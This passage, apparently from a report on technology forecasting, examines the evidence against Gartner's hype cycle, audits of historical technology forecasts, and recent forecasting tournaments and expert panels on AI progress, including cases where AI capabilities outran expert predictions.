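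A technology's disappearance from the chart also doesn't necessarily mean it failed. Gartner's analysts have limited space and have at times capped a technology's stay at three years to make room for new ones. They dropped "big data" in 2015, when companies were using it widely. Other entries merge, split or change names. Mullany's count shows that the charts rarely document a full cycle, but it doesn't show that 50 technologies failed.

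The Economist extended his work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It traced technologies through Gartner's charts and, with its own calculations, estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover.

If 20 technologies in 100 complete the cycle, and those 20 are the 40% that get out of the trough, then about 50 fell into it and about 30 stayed there. The other 50 or so never fell in. Some of those succeeded without a crash, and The Economist names cloud computing, solar power and social media as examples.

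These estimates depend heavily on judgement. Mullany counted cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that followed the curve. The Economist describes cloud computing as rising in a nearly straight line, and cites the 3D printer in every home as a boom that never came back. Both may be right about 3D printing, which became useful in factories but not in most homes. Some technologies that fell out of favour may also recover later. In 2003 Linden and Fenn called video on demand a "ghost", a technology that basically works but too few people want, and streaming has since made it common.

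Even so, the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the curve to hold as a general rule. In practice, the curve misleads because it shows a recovery that many technologies never have. This matters most in the trough, where people tend to invoke the curve. There, a technology that will recover can look the same as one that won't, with failed trials, bad press and companies closing. People think of railways and the internet because they survived their crashes, and few remember the technologies that didn't.

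### Following a technology from chart to chart

In 2010 Gartner placed augmented reality, which overlays computer images on a person's view of the world, near the peak of its chart and expected it to reach the plateau in five to ten years. In 2018 it was in the trough, and Gartner still expected it to take five to ten years, which moved the forecast arrival from 2015–2020 to 2023–2028. Measured from 2010 to the middle of each range, the expected wait grew from 7.5 years to 15.5, a delay ratio of about 2.1 even if the second forecast was right. Augmented reality left the chart in 2019 without having reached the slope, so later charts don't show whether it succeeded.

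Speech recognition took even longer. It was on the first chart in 1995, and Mullany writes that people thought it was almost ready then, though it needed decades more. By 2003, Linden and Fenn had put speech recognition in call centres on the slope and on desktop computers in the trough.

In 2024, Gartner moved cloud AI services back from the slope to the bottom of the trough, as Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported. The move was unusual. A Gartner analyst had told an interviewer, "We never go backwards", because that would amount to admitting a mistake. When analysts have moved a technology too far along the curve, they may leave it there until the market catches up. This hides errors from anyone who reconstructs a technology's history from the charts, and makes progress look smoother than it was.

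### Why expectations rise too high

The sociology of expectations studies the effects of promises before anyone can know whether they will come true. A bold promise can attract money, staff and partners, while a cautious rival may get none. Once others have committed, the people who made the promise have reason to keep promoting it.

Fosdick described these incentives from his own experience as an industry analyst. Trade magazines need alarming headlines, and vendors have to use the latest buzzwords or risk losing sales. He wrote that clients paid him well to talk about new trends but would not pay for a talk on a mature product that thousands of them used. This is one man's testimony, though he was describing a practice he profited from.

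Firmer evidence shows that investors reward a label. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, 2001) studied companies that switched to internet-style names during the dotcom boom. Their shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, and the effect was similar regardless of how much business the company did online. Researchers relabel their work too, sometimes to escape a bad reputation. After funding for AI collapsed in the late 1980s, many switched to terms like "machine learning" or "informatics", so tracking the name "AI" would have shown a deeper trough than tracking the research itself.

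The best measurements of press attention come from medicine. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers they described and the news stories that followed. Forty per cent of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. The comparison cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but it shows that much of it was already in the releases.

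Feedback between the press and investors could produce the whole hype curve. *Modeling Hype* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which media attention amplifies expectations, disappointing performance slows adoption, and both recover as the technology improves. The depth of the trough depends on how strongly the media react and how slowly people revise their expectations. The simulation shows that such a cycle is possible but not that it is common, and the paper's summary describes the empirical evidence for hype cycles as mixed.

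Gartner also contributes to this feedback. Its analysts say that vendors sometimes change their plans to suit the chart, and one described large American banks that used it to decide how to spend their innovation budgets. A technology near the peak may therefore attract money partly because Gartner put it there.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that hype always benefits some people and harms others. Britain's railway mania is an example. Shareholders lost money in the crash, but their capital built much of the rail network. A forecaster who sees hype can therefore expect heavy spending, but can't conclude from the hype that the technology will work.

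### Gartner's defence

Gartner has answered its critics by saying that the curve describes people. Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies conform to it because people are the constant, and Fenn has called it a mirror held up to reality. On this reading, the curve doesn't predict that a given product will succeed, so the tests count less strongly against it. The tests also relied on where Gartner's analysts placed each technology, and didn't measure the public's expectations independently. A better test would track technologies chosen in advance, counting articles, searches and investments over many years.

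But Gartner also presents the hype cycle as a forecast. Linden and Fenn say that most technologies will "inevitably" pass through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, and Gartner tells clients today that its method shows "how a technology or application will evolve over time". The evidence from Gartner's own charts is against both claims.

The 2003 guide does list exceptions. Some fast technologies skip the peak and the trough, "phoenix" technologies repeat the cycle, "ghosts" wait for years, and others become extinct before the plateau. These exceptions are realistic, but with all of them included, almost any history fits the model, so forecasters can no longer use it to predict what will happen.

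The other half of the defence is that the chart helps clients time their purchases. Its basic advice is sensible: a company should not buy or dismiss a technology merely because of how fashionable it is. None of the three tests examined whether clients who follow the charts do better than similar companies that ignore them. One analyst recalled clients who bought a technology early because of its position on the chart and then could not deploy it, but a few complaints are too little evidence to answer that question.

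The Economist estimates that four in ten technologies recover from the trough. On that estimate, a company that loses its whole stake on the other six needs the winners to return two and a half times the stake to break even. A buyer who assumes recovery will pay too much. Linden and Fenn themselves recommend other tools for deciding which technologies to adopt, such as scorecards that rate them against each other.

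### Where Gartner has put AI

Gartner put generative AI at the peak in 2023 and expected it to bring "transformational benefit" within two to five years, according to APMdigest's *Gartner Emergent AI Will Have a Profound Impact on Business and Society*. Gartner placed it past the peak in 2024 and in the trough in 2025. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were at the peak in 2025.

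Generative AI slid down the curve while AI systems were rapidly becoming more capable, but companies had become less confident that they would profit. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* quotes Gartner's June 2024 report as saying that in most cases the technology had yet to deliver the business value people anticipated. Anyone who took the trough as a sign that capabilities were stalling would have been badly wrong. The Economist made a related mistake in 2024 when it suggested "easy come, easy go" as a guide to AI's future. Six in ten may be a fair estimate for technologies in the trough as a group, but it is little help in predicting what will happen to one that is still improving quickly.

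AI adoption also fits poorly with Gartner's 2003 guide, in which a technology leaving the trough has often reached far fewer than 5% of its potential users. ChatGPT already had 100 million users when Gartner put generative AI at the peak. Gartner (2026) reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, only a year after it placed them at the peak. An organisation can deploy an agent without relying on it, but 17% is still high for a technology that should have almost no users under the original scheme.

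Humanoid robots are at an earlier point. Gartner put "humanoid working robots" in the first phase of its 2024 chart for emerging technologies. In October 2026 it said that organisations' adoption of "physical AI", a broader category that includes other kinds of robot, was accelerating. A buyer can infer from a first-phase placement that the technology is immature, but not that a useful product will follow, because the chart shows every technology on the same line to the plateau.

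Gartner's dated forecasts are more informative than the positions it plots on the hype cycle. It expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control. More than 60% of organisations expect to have deployed agents within two years. Both could come true, because a company can cancel one project and keep another. The second figure is based on organisations' intentions, so it may well be too high, but a survey in late 2028 could measure by how much.

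## Audits of past forecasts

The most direct way to learn whether forecasters expect too much is to check every forecast in a complete list of old ones. Few researchers have done this, and their main results range from 14% to 76% correct. Much of that gap comes from how they defined success. Many forecasts pass if the technology only has to exist by the stated year, but fail if the date must also be roughly right.

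### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of experts rate them all. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the audit for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, explains the method in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Eight judges scored each forecast from 1 to 5: 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", and 5 a baffling prediction. About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

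The judges gave their best scores to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computing and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. He suggests that computing costs were already falling steadily in 1967, and computing power rising, so Kahn and Wiener could extend a trend that then continued for decades, whereas hibernation had no such trend.

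The 45% figure depends on a strict pass mark. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. The audit also could not detect forecasts that were too pessimistic, only ones that were too optimistic. Because the forecasts were for the year 2000, an innovation that arrived in 1975 counted as a success even if Kahn and Wiener had expected it to take much longer.

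They were certainly too confident, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, and only 45 of the hundred were right. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading but rejected it, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave chances of between about 17% and 83%. They must therefore have thought the items on the main list more likely than that. But nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so we cannot tell whether 45 was a good or poor result.

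### Military forecasts for 2020

Army researchers later found a similar gap between information technology and everything else. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

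The average grade was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times if a grade of 0.5 counts as correct, and about once in 30 if it doesn't. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

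These grades, however, measure only capability. A forecast counted as entirely true if engineers in any country had built the system and proved it in tests, or if someone was selling it or using it experimentally. Kott and Perconti defend this standard by pointing out that armies often wait to field a weapon until a war requires it, for reasons that have little to do with the technology. The standard is reasonable for someone planning research, but a forecaster can learn little from a high grade about when most armies will rely on a robot scout.

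Some of the graders' choices probably lowered the score. They removed qualifications, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available by 2020". They also included forecasts that contradicted each other. One writer expected no laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft, while two others expected aircraft with lasers that could destroy other aircraft. Because the paper came out in 2018, the graders could not count anything that arrived in the two years before the 2020 deadline.

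Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of forecasts pointed to a direction of research that was still active and promising, though a forecast can meet that standard without ever coming true. In 2025 they told NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* that accuracy was "76% or better", depending on the definition (Kott and Perconti, 2025). The 76% figure is more useful, but it measures only whether something existed.

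### When the date has to be right

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date (a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3), so a ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years. About 38–39% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, as Kott and Perconti report, but only 14% of longer ones did.

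Kott and Perconti contrast that 14% with their own 76%, but the two numbers measure different things. Suppose a 1996 forecast predicted a weapon for 2020, and engineers had it working in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye's team would count it as a failure because the weapon took 9 years instead of 24, a delay ratio of 0.375.

Fye's team examined nine characteristics, and only the forecaster's method and the length of the forecast had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate about when an event would happen, while experts relying on judgement were better at saying whether it would happen. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies did better than the rest, though the data do not show why. This is evidence against the belief that robot forecasts are always the worst, but the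 difference may be due to chance.

Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts about population, energy, the economy and technology from 16 documents, and could verify 435 of them. This time, forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than those for ten. The mix of subjects may partly explain this, since a country's population is easier to forecast than its inventions. The documents also include *The Year 2000*, so this audit and Albright's are not fully independent.

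Both teams found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This is good evidence that events often arrive early, but it doesn't show that the errors balance overall, so it doesn't contradict the common belief that forecasters are too optimistic. Mullins measures the error from the date on which the event happened, which leaves out forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. If 100 forecasts are past their due dates, and 30 events came early, 30 came late and 40 still haven't come, the errors balance among the events that happened, but 70 of the 100 forecasts were too optimistic.

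Muehlhauser concluded that he had learned less from such audits than he had hoped. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, since being right half the time is good for a forecaster who claimed 50% confidence but bad for one who claimed 90%. There is usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with either, so a forecaster can score well by choosing easy questions.

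### Surveys, magazines and sales

A Delphi survey polls a group of experts several times and shows them one another's answers between rounds. In a 1981 Delphi survey on mental health care, experts predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right, according to Kott and Perconti's review of earlier audits, but someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

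A 2026 study of Delphi surveys found that forecasts were least accurate for technologies just entering practical use. A plausible reason is that laboratory results are little help with the remaining questions about price, reliability and demand, and sales are too recent to show a trend. Household robots and smart glasses are at about this stage now.

Few audits test adoption directly. One that does is William Halal's assessment of TechCast, a forecasting project he runs, which predicts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Halal reports average errors of +3 and −1 years on ten-year forecasts, which would be an excellent record. However, he was assessing his own project, and he apparently relied on experts' opinions about whether a technology had reached 30%.

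In *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), the technology analyst Jeffrey Funk checks forecasts against sales, a harder test than expert opinion. In 2001 America's National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. Funk puts the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, its most heavily promoted products, at far less than $5 billion, or under 0.5% of the forecast. The comparison exaggerates the error, because a broader definition of nanotechnology would include any product with nanoscale parts, such as computer chips, but the forecast was still a poor guide for anyone investing in nanotubes.

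Funk is equally critical of magazines such as *MIT Technology Review*, which publishes a list of ten breakthrough technologies every year. He argues that, when checked against the market, many magazine forecasts have either failed to come true or repeated much the same technologies each year under new names. The magazine has since published an essay on the failures by Fábio Duarte, who teaches a course about them. MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops* introduces the essay by saying that some of the picks changed the world while others failed. Neither Funk nor Duarte gives a failure rate, which would be hard to calculate because calling a technology a breakthrough does not specify how much of it people will buy or by when.

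### Brooks's running scorecard

The audit of Rodney Brooks's dated forecasts is still in progress. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) wrote that he published them because he had noticed that people underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof of concept. His tables on cars, robots, AI and spaceflight contain 53 dates. Thirty-six are "no earlier than" a given year, six are "not in my lifetime", ten are "by" a given year and one is a bare year. Only the ten "by" dates and the bare year could turn out wrong because an event came late.

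Brooks (2020) counted five accurate predictions and no errors in either direction. In a later scorecard, he counted 14 accurate predictions and one that was too pessimistic. By mid-2026, he had settled 34 of the 53 dates.

Electric cars show how lenient the "no earlier than" rule can be. In 2018 Brooks wrote that they would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and enthusiasts called him a pessimist. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%, even though buyers had rushed to use a tax credit before it expired. Brooks marks the forecast as accurate and, in the same passage, calls it probably wildly optimistic. Both judgments are fair, but a carmaker that had built factories to meet that demand in 2027 would care only that the forecast was too optimistic.

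His "by" dates are more informative. He correctly expected an American rocket to carry people into orbit by 2021, which SpaceX achieved in 2020. He also expected two companies to have done it by 2022, but Boeing became the second only in June 2024, a delay ratio of about 1.3. Because he gave so few "by" dates, his conclusion that he was slightly too optimistic rests largely on his own comments about his other dates. Those comments are candid, and he has no obvious reason to invent errors, but they don't measure how far off his forecasts were.

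Brooks grades his own forecasts, so their wording matters. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would be something beyond deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He marked this correct when large language models arrived, but a stricter judge could have marked it wrong because they are a form of deep learning, as he explains elsewhere in the same scorecard. He was harder on his forecast that a conversational agent with long-term memory of context would be on the market in 2025. He says he was too optimistic, because language models lack a proper memory of past events. In 2024, however, ChatGPT gained a memory that carries over between conversations, so he might reasonably have marked that forecast correct.

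The same problem arises when a technology arrives in a different form from the one forecast. Brooks expected driverless taxis to pick people up anywhere in part of a major city no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, eight years early. Because remote staff help the cars, he created a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of counting the forecast as a miss. The category covers achievements that resemble the forecast but fall short of what companies had promised. Under the looser definition he later accepted for fifty cities, the 2032 forecast was far too pessimistic, with a delay ratio of about 0.43 measured against the earliest date he allowed.

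In mid-2026 he also settled seven predictions before their dates, six in his own favour. Most of these early decisions were safe, since electric cars could hardly triple their share of sales in a few months. He was less cautious with two predictions about robots, one that would physically help elderly people and one that would carry parcels into houses. He ruled out both before 2028 because he had seen no real progress in more than eight years. He will probably be right, but he is assuming that progress will stay slow for another eighteen months.

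Brooks's two largest misses show the danger of that assumption. One was the rapid growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9. At the start of 2018, SpaceX had used a recovered booster for only five launches. About half of the launches since then have been for SpaceX itself, many of them carrying its Starlink internet satellites, so it did not have to wait for outside buyers to change their habits, one of the usual causes of slow adoption. But its next rocket, Starship, had still not reached orbit by January 2026, and Brooks's forecasts for it proved too optimistic, although he had considered them cautious.

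Language models were the other surprise. Three of Brooks's AI forecasts were about how soon researchers and the press would start to discuss the limits of deep learning. A reader who took them as forecasts of the technology itself would have expected too little from it.

### How forecasters underestimated the mobile phone

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list included personal pagers and "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", so the idea was familiar long before the first commercial networks opened. Forecasters misjudged how many people would want a pocket phone.

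*Cutting the cord* (The Economist, 1999) describes the best-known example. In the early 1980s AT&T asked McKinsey how many mobile phones would be in use worldwide in 2000. The consultants noted that handsets were heavy, batteries ran down quickly, coverage was patchy and calls were very expensive, and they forecast about 900,000. AT&T left the mobile business, then bought America's largest mobile operator in 1994.

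Later accounts often apply the figure to the United States alone. Even on that reading the error was enormous, because the American industry association CTIA counted 109 million subscribers at the end of 2000, about 120 times the forecast. It had counted about 680,000 at the end of 1986 and 1.2 million a year later, so the country passed 900,000 in 1987. If we date the forecast to 1982, the delay ratio is:

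(1987 − 1982) ÷ (2000 − 1982) = 5 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.28

The market reached 900,000 in little more than a quarter of the expected time. The mistake was larger than that ratio suggests, because the ratio leaves out the hundredfold growth that followed.

The consultants described the phones of their day accurately but expected too little improvement. Cheaper chips made handsets smaller and networks less expensive, and each new subscriber gave others another reason to buy a phone. Martin Cooper, who led the Motorola team that built the first handheld mobile phone, made the same mistake. He told the Christian Science Monitor in 1981 that mobile phones would never replace local wired lines because they would not be cheap enough, even beyond his listeners' lifetimes. By late 2016, more than half of American homes had a mobile phone and no landline.

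Andy Grove's forecast is harder to score because he gave no date. In 1992 Grove, the head of the chipmaker Intel, dismissed the idea of a communicator in every pocket as a pipe dream driven by greed, according to Private Internet Access' *The Most Interesting Tech Predictions (Hits & Misses)*. Apple's handheld Newton went on sale the next year and failed, so he would have looked right for about fifteen years, until smartphones proved him wrong.

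Famous cases like these don't show how common underestimates are. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues that exceptions to the usual over-optimism arise because nobody knows what people will want to do with an invention. Ken Olsen, who built a major computer company, doubted that anyone needed a computer at home. The same uncertainty can also lead to overestimates. For about two centuries, Odlyzko writes, people have predicted that better communication would reduce travel, yet the two have grown together.

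The worst underestimates may be the technologies that nobody forecast, and the audits leave those out. Kott and Perconti consider a missed technology as serious as a false alarm, since an army could face a weapon it never prepared for, but they did not try to count the misses. Counting is difficult because writers have published so many stories that one of them will match nearly any invention. A reader who commented on *Futurism's Track Record* named home computers and the web as inventions that futurists had missed, and another reader pointed to a 1946 story by Murray Leinster with networked home computers and something like a search engine. Such a match doesn't help someone who has to choose among the stories in advance.

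### Fields, horizons and directions

The clearest pattern is that the judges in both Albright's audit and the Army's rated forecasts about handling information much higher than forecasts about physical machines. The forecasts about machines that failed were too optimistic, because the technology had not arrived by the deadline. The two audits cover different subjects and periods, which makes their agreement somewhat more credible. Fye's result for robots is the main evidence against this pattern. It may mean that robot forecasts for narrow, well-defined jobs are more reliable than the promises that make the news, but Fye's audit did not test that.

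Accuracy shows a weaker pattern by forecast horizon. Fye's team found a sharp drop in accuracy beyond ten years, and Mullins found no further drop at longer ranges. Neither result supports the version of Amara's law in which short-range forecasts come true late and long-range ones early. The forecasts Albright audited looked 33 years ahead, and more than half had not come true by the deadline. Amara could still be right about technology as a whole, because the web and other inventions missing from the old lists also contributed to long-run change.

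The direction of the error also depends on what is being forecast. Forecasters tend to expect new physical products to work sooner than they do, but some of their largest underestimates are of how widely a product will spread once it works and its price is falling. Mobile phones and Falcon 9 are examples, though two striking cases cannot establish a rule. *Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impression, from reading many old predictions, that educated opinion almost always underestimates what will become possible. Futurists, in this account, judge that much better, but they set their dates too early and are poor at guessing which working inventions will make commercial sense.

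## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI

Forecasting tournaments avoid the vague wording and missing confidence levels that Muehlhauser found in old forecasts. Each participant gives a probability for every question, and the organisers write down beforehand what will count as a yes, who will judge it and when.

The organisers can then score each probability, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so they have no incentive to exaggerate.

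Because everyone answers the same questions, organisers can also compare participants' forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change. The older audits could seldom do this. A tournament's results still depend on which questions someone thought to ask.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 169 participants were either experts in one of these subjects or superforecasters, people who had made accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers gave them incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants could change their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released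 ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
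| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. On the Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

These four surprises are weaker evidence than they look, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them. Four independent results that each had a 10% chance would all happen one time in 10,000, but if they always happened together, all four would happen one time in ten.

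On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times.

Superforecasters expected less progress than experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities,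 for which assuming little change works well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was no evidence that the median beat trend extrapolation.

Surveys suggest that AI researchers too had expected slower progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), their estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have moved consistently earlier. But forecasters sometimes expect too much of AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on a survey in which 413 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Three of the project's staff who published their results finished 10th, 16th and 41st. Each made their worst error by expecting too much progress, one on a test of fixing software faults and the other two on a test of AI research tasks.

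### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's forecasters answered its AI questions before they had seen ChatGPT. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer survey of people who have seen it. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers roughly once a month. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. For a quantity such as a market share, each person gives a middle estimate, a low estimate that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

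The groups of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts, although individuals within each group disagreed widely. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees' answers extra weight, which hardly changed the results. The low response could still matter, because weighting cannot recover what the employees who declined to answer knew about unreleased systems.

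The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, compared with about 4.1% in November 2024. A quarter said 9% or less, and another quarter said 30% or more. The survey gave them an older estimate of 2% as the starting point, so they thought they were forecasting a ninefold rise. They might well have forecast more if they had seen the revised figure of 4.1%.

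The median expert also expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024. The starting figure is rough because Murphy and colleagues divided the rides Waymo reported in April 2025, about 36,000 a day, by an estimate of 13.6 million daily rides industry-wide in 2024. To reach 20%, the share would have to double just over six times in about six years. Even then, most Americans would presumably still drive themselves, so robotaxis would remain far from mass adoption.

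The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which would require the share to triple every year from 2024. Growth could then slow to about 40% a year and the share would still reach 20% in 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, assumed that the share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he compares capability to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, as companies deal with one city and one regulator after another. The median superforecaster expected only 8% in 2030. The 2027 figure will therefore be a good early test of whether AI experts overestimate how fast machines will spread.

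The institute at first misreported one of the panel's results, saying that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and robots can do housework in any home. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that description in 2030. A respondent certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 77% "slow" would answer 23% while giving "rapid" almost no chance of being the majority's choice. The institute has since corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

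### How the panel's views have moved

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the panel again rated AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium". Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between the two groups. Most people moved by a point or less, and 11% lowered their rating by more than a point. The institute did not repeat its questions on vehicles or working hours, so the survey doesn't show whether the panel's views on those had changed.

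The same survey asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and finds the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected that length to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, so on this question the superforecasters were no longer the more sceptical group. Both groups expected about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR reported three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth the panel expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

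Even so, the panel expected artificial general intelligence much later. The institute defined this as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave even odds that it would be by 2050. Together, those answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

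### When capability outran the forecasts

Some of the panel's forecasts about AI capabilities have already proved far too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years before that date. The set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so a little luck would have made a large difference to the score.

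In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven unsolved mathematics problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The median expert estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

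On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

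A straight line between the panel's 2030 and 2040 forecasts reaches 50% in mid-2038, nearly 13 years after the survey. The proof came about 14 months after the survey, so the delay ratio (actual time divided by forecast time) was roughly 0.09.

The official result is less clear because the question depends on recognition by Clay, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If Clay recognised this proof in early 2029, the delay ratio would be about a quarter. The one prize it has awarded came after a wait of more than seven years, and a similar wait now would make "no" the official answer for 2030. Some panel members gave low forecasts for this reason, and they may still be right about the prize. Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027 because of these requirements, but 40% for 2030.

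One event cannot show that 20% was the wrong probability, but it helps in judging the reasons people gave for their forecasts. Many of those with low forecasts relied on the historical record of one solution in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another by the end of 2030, with or without AI, would have been about 19%, almost exactly the panel's median. But that record described human mathematicians, so it was a poor reference class for AI. Others argued that current AI systems could not do the creative work such problems require, and the proof is strong evidence against that claim. The median also doesn't show that a quarter of the experts had given at least an even chance of a solution by 2030.

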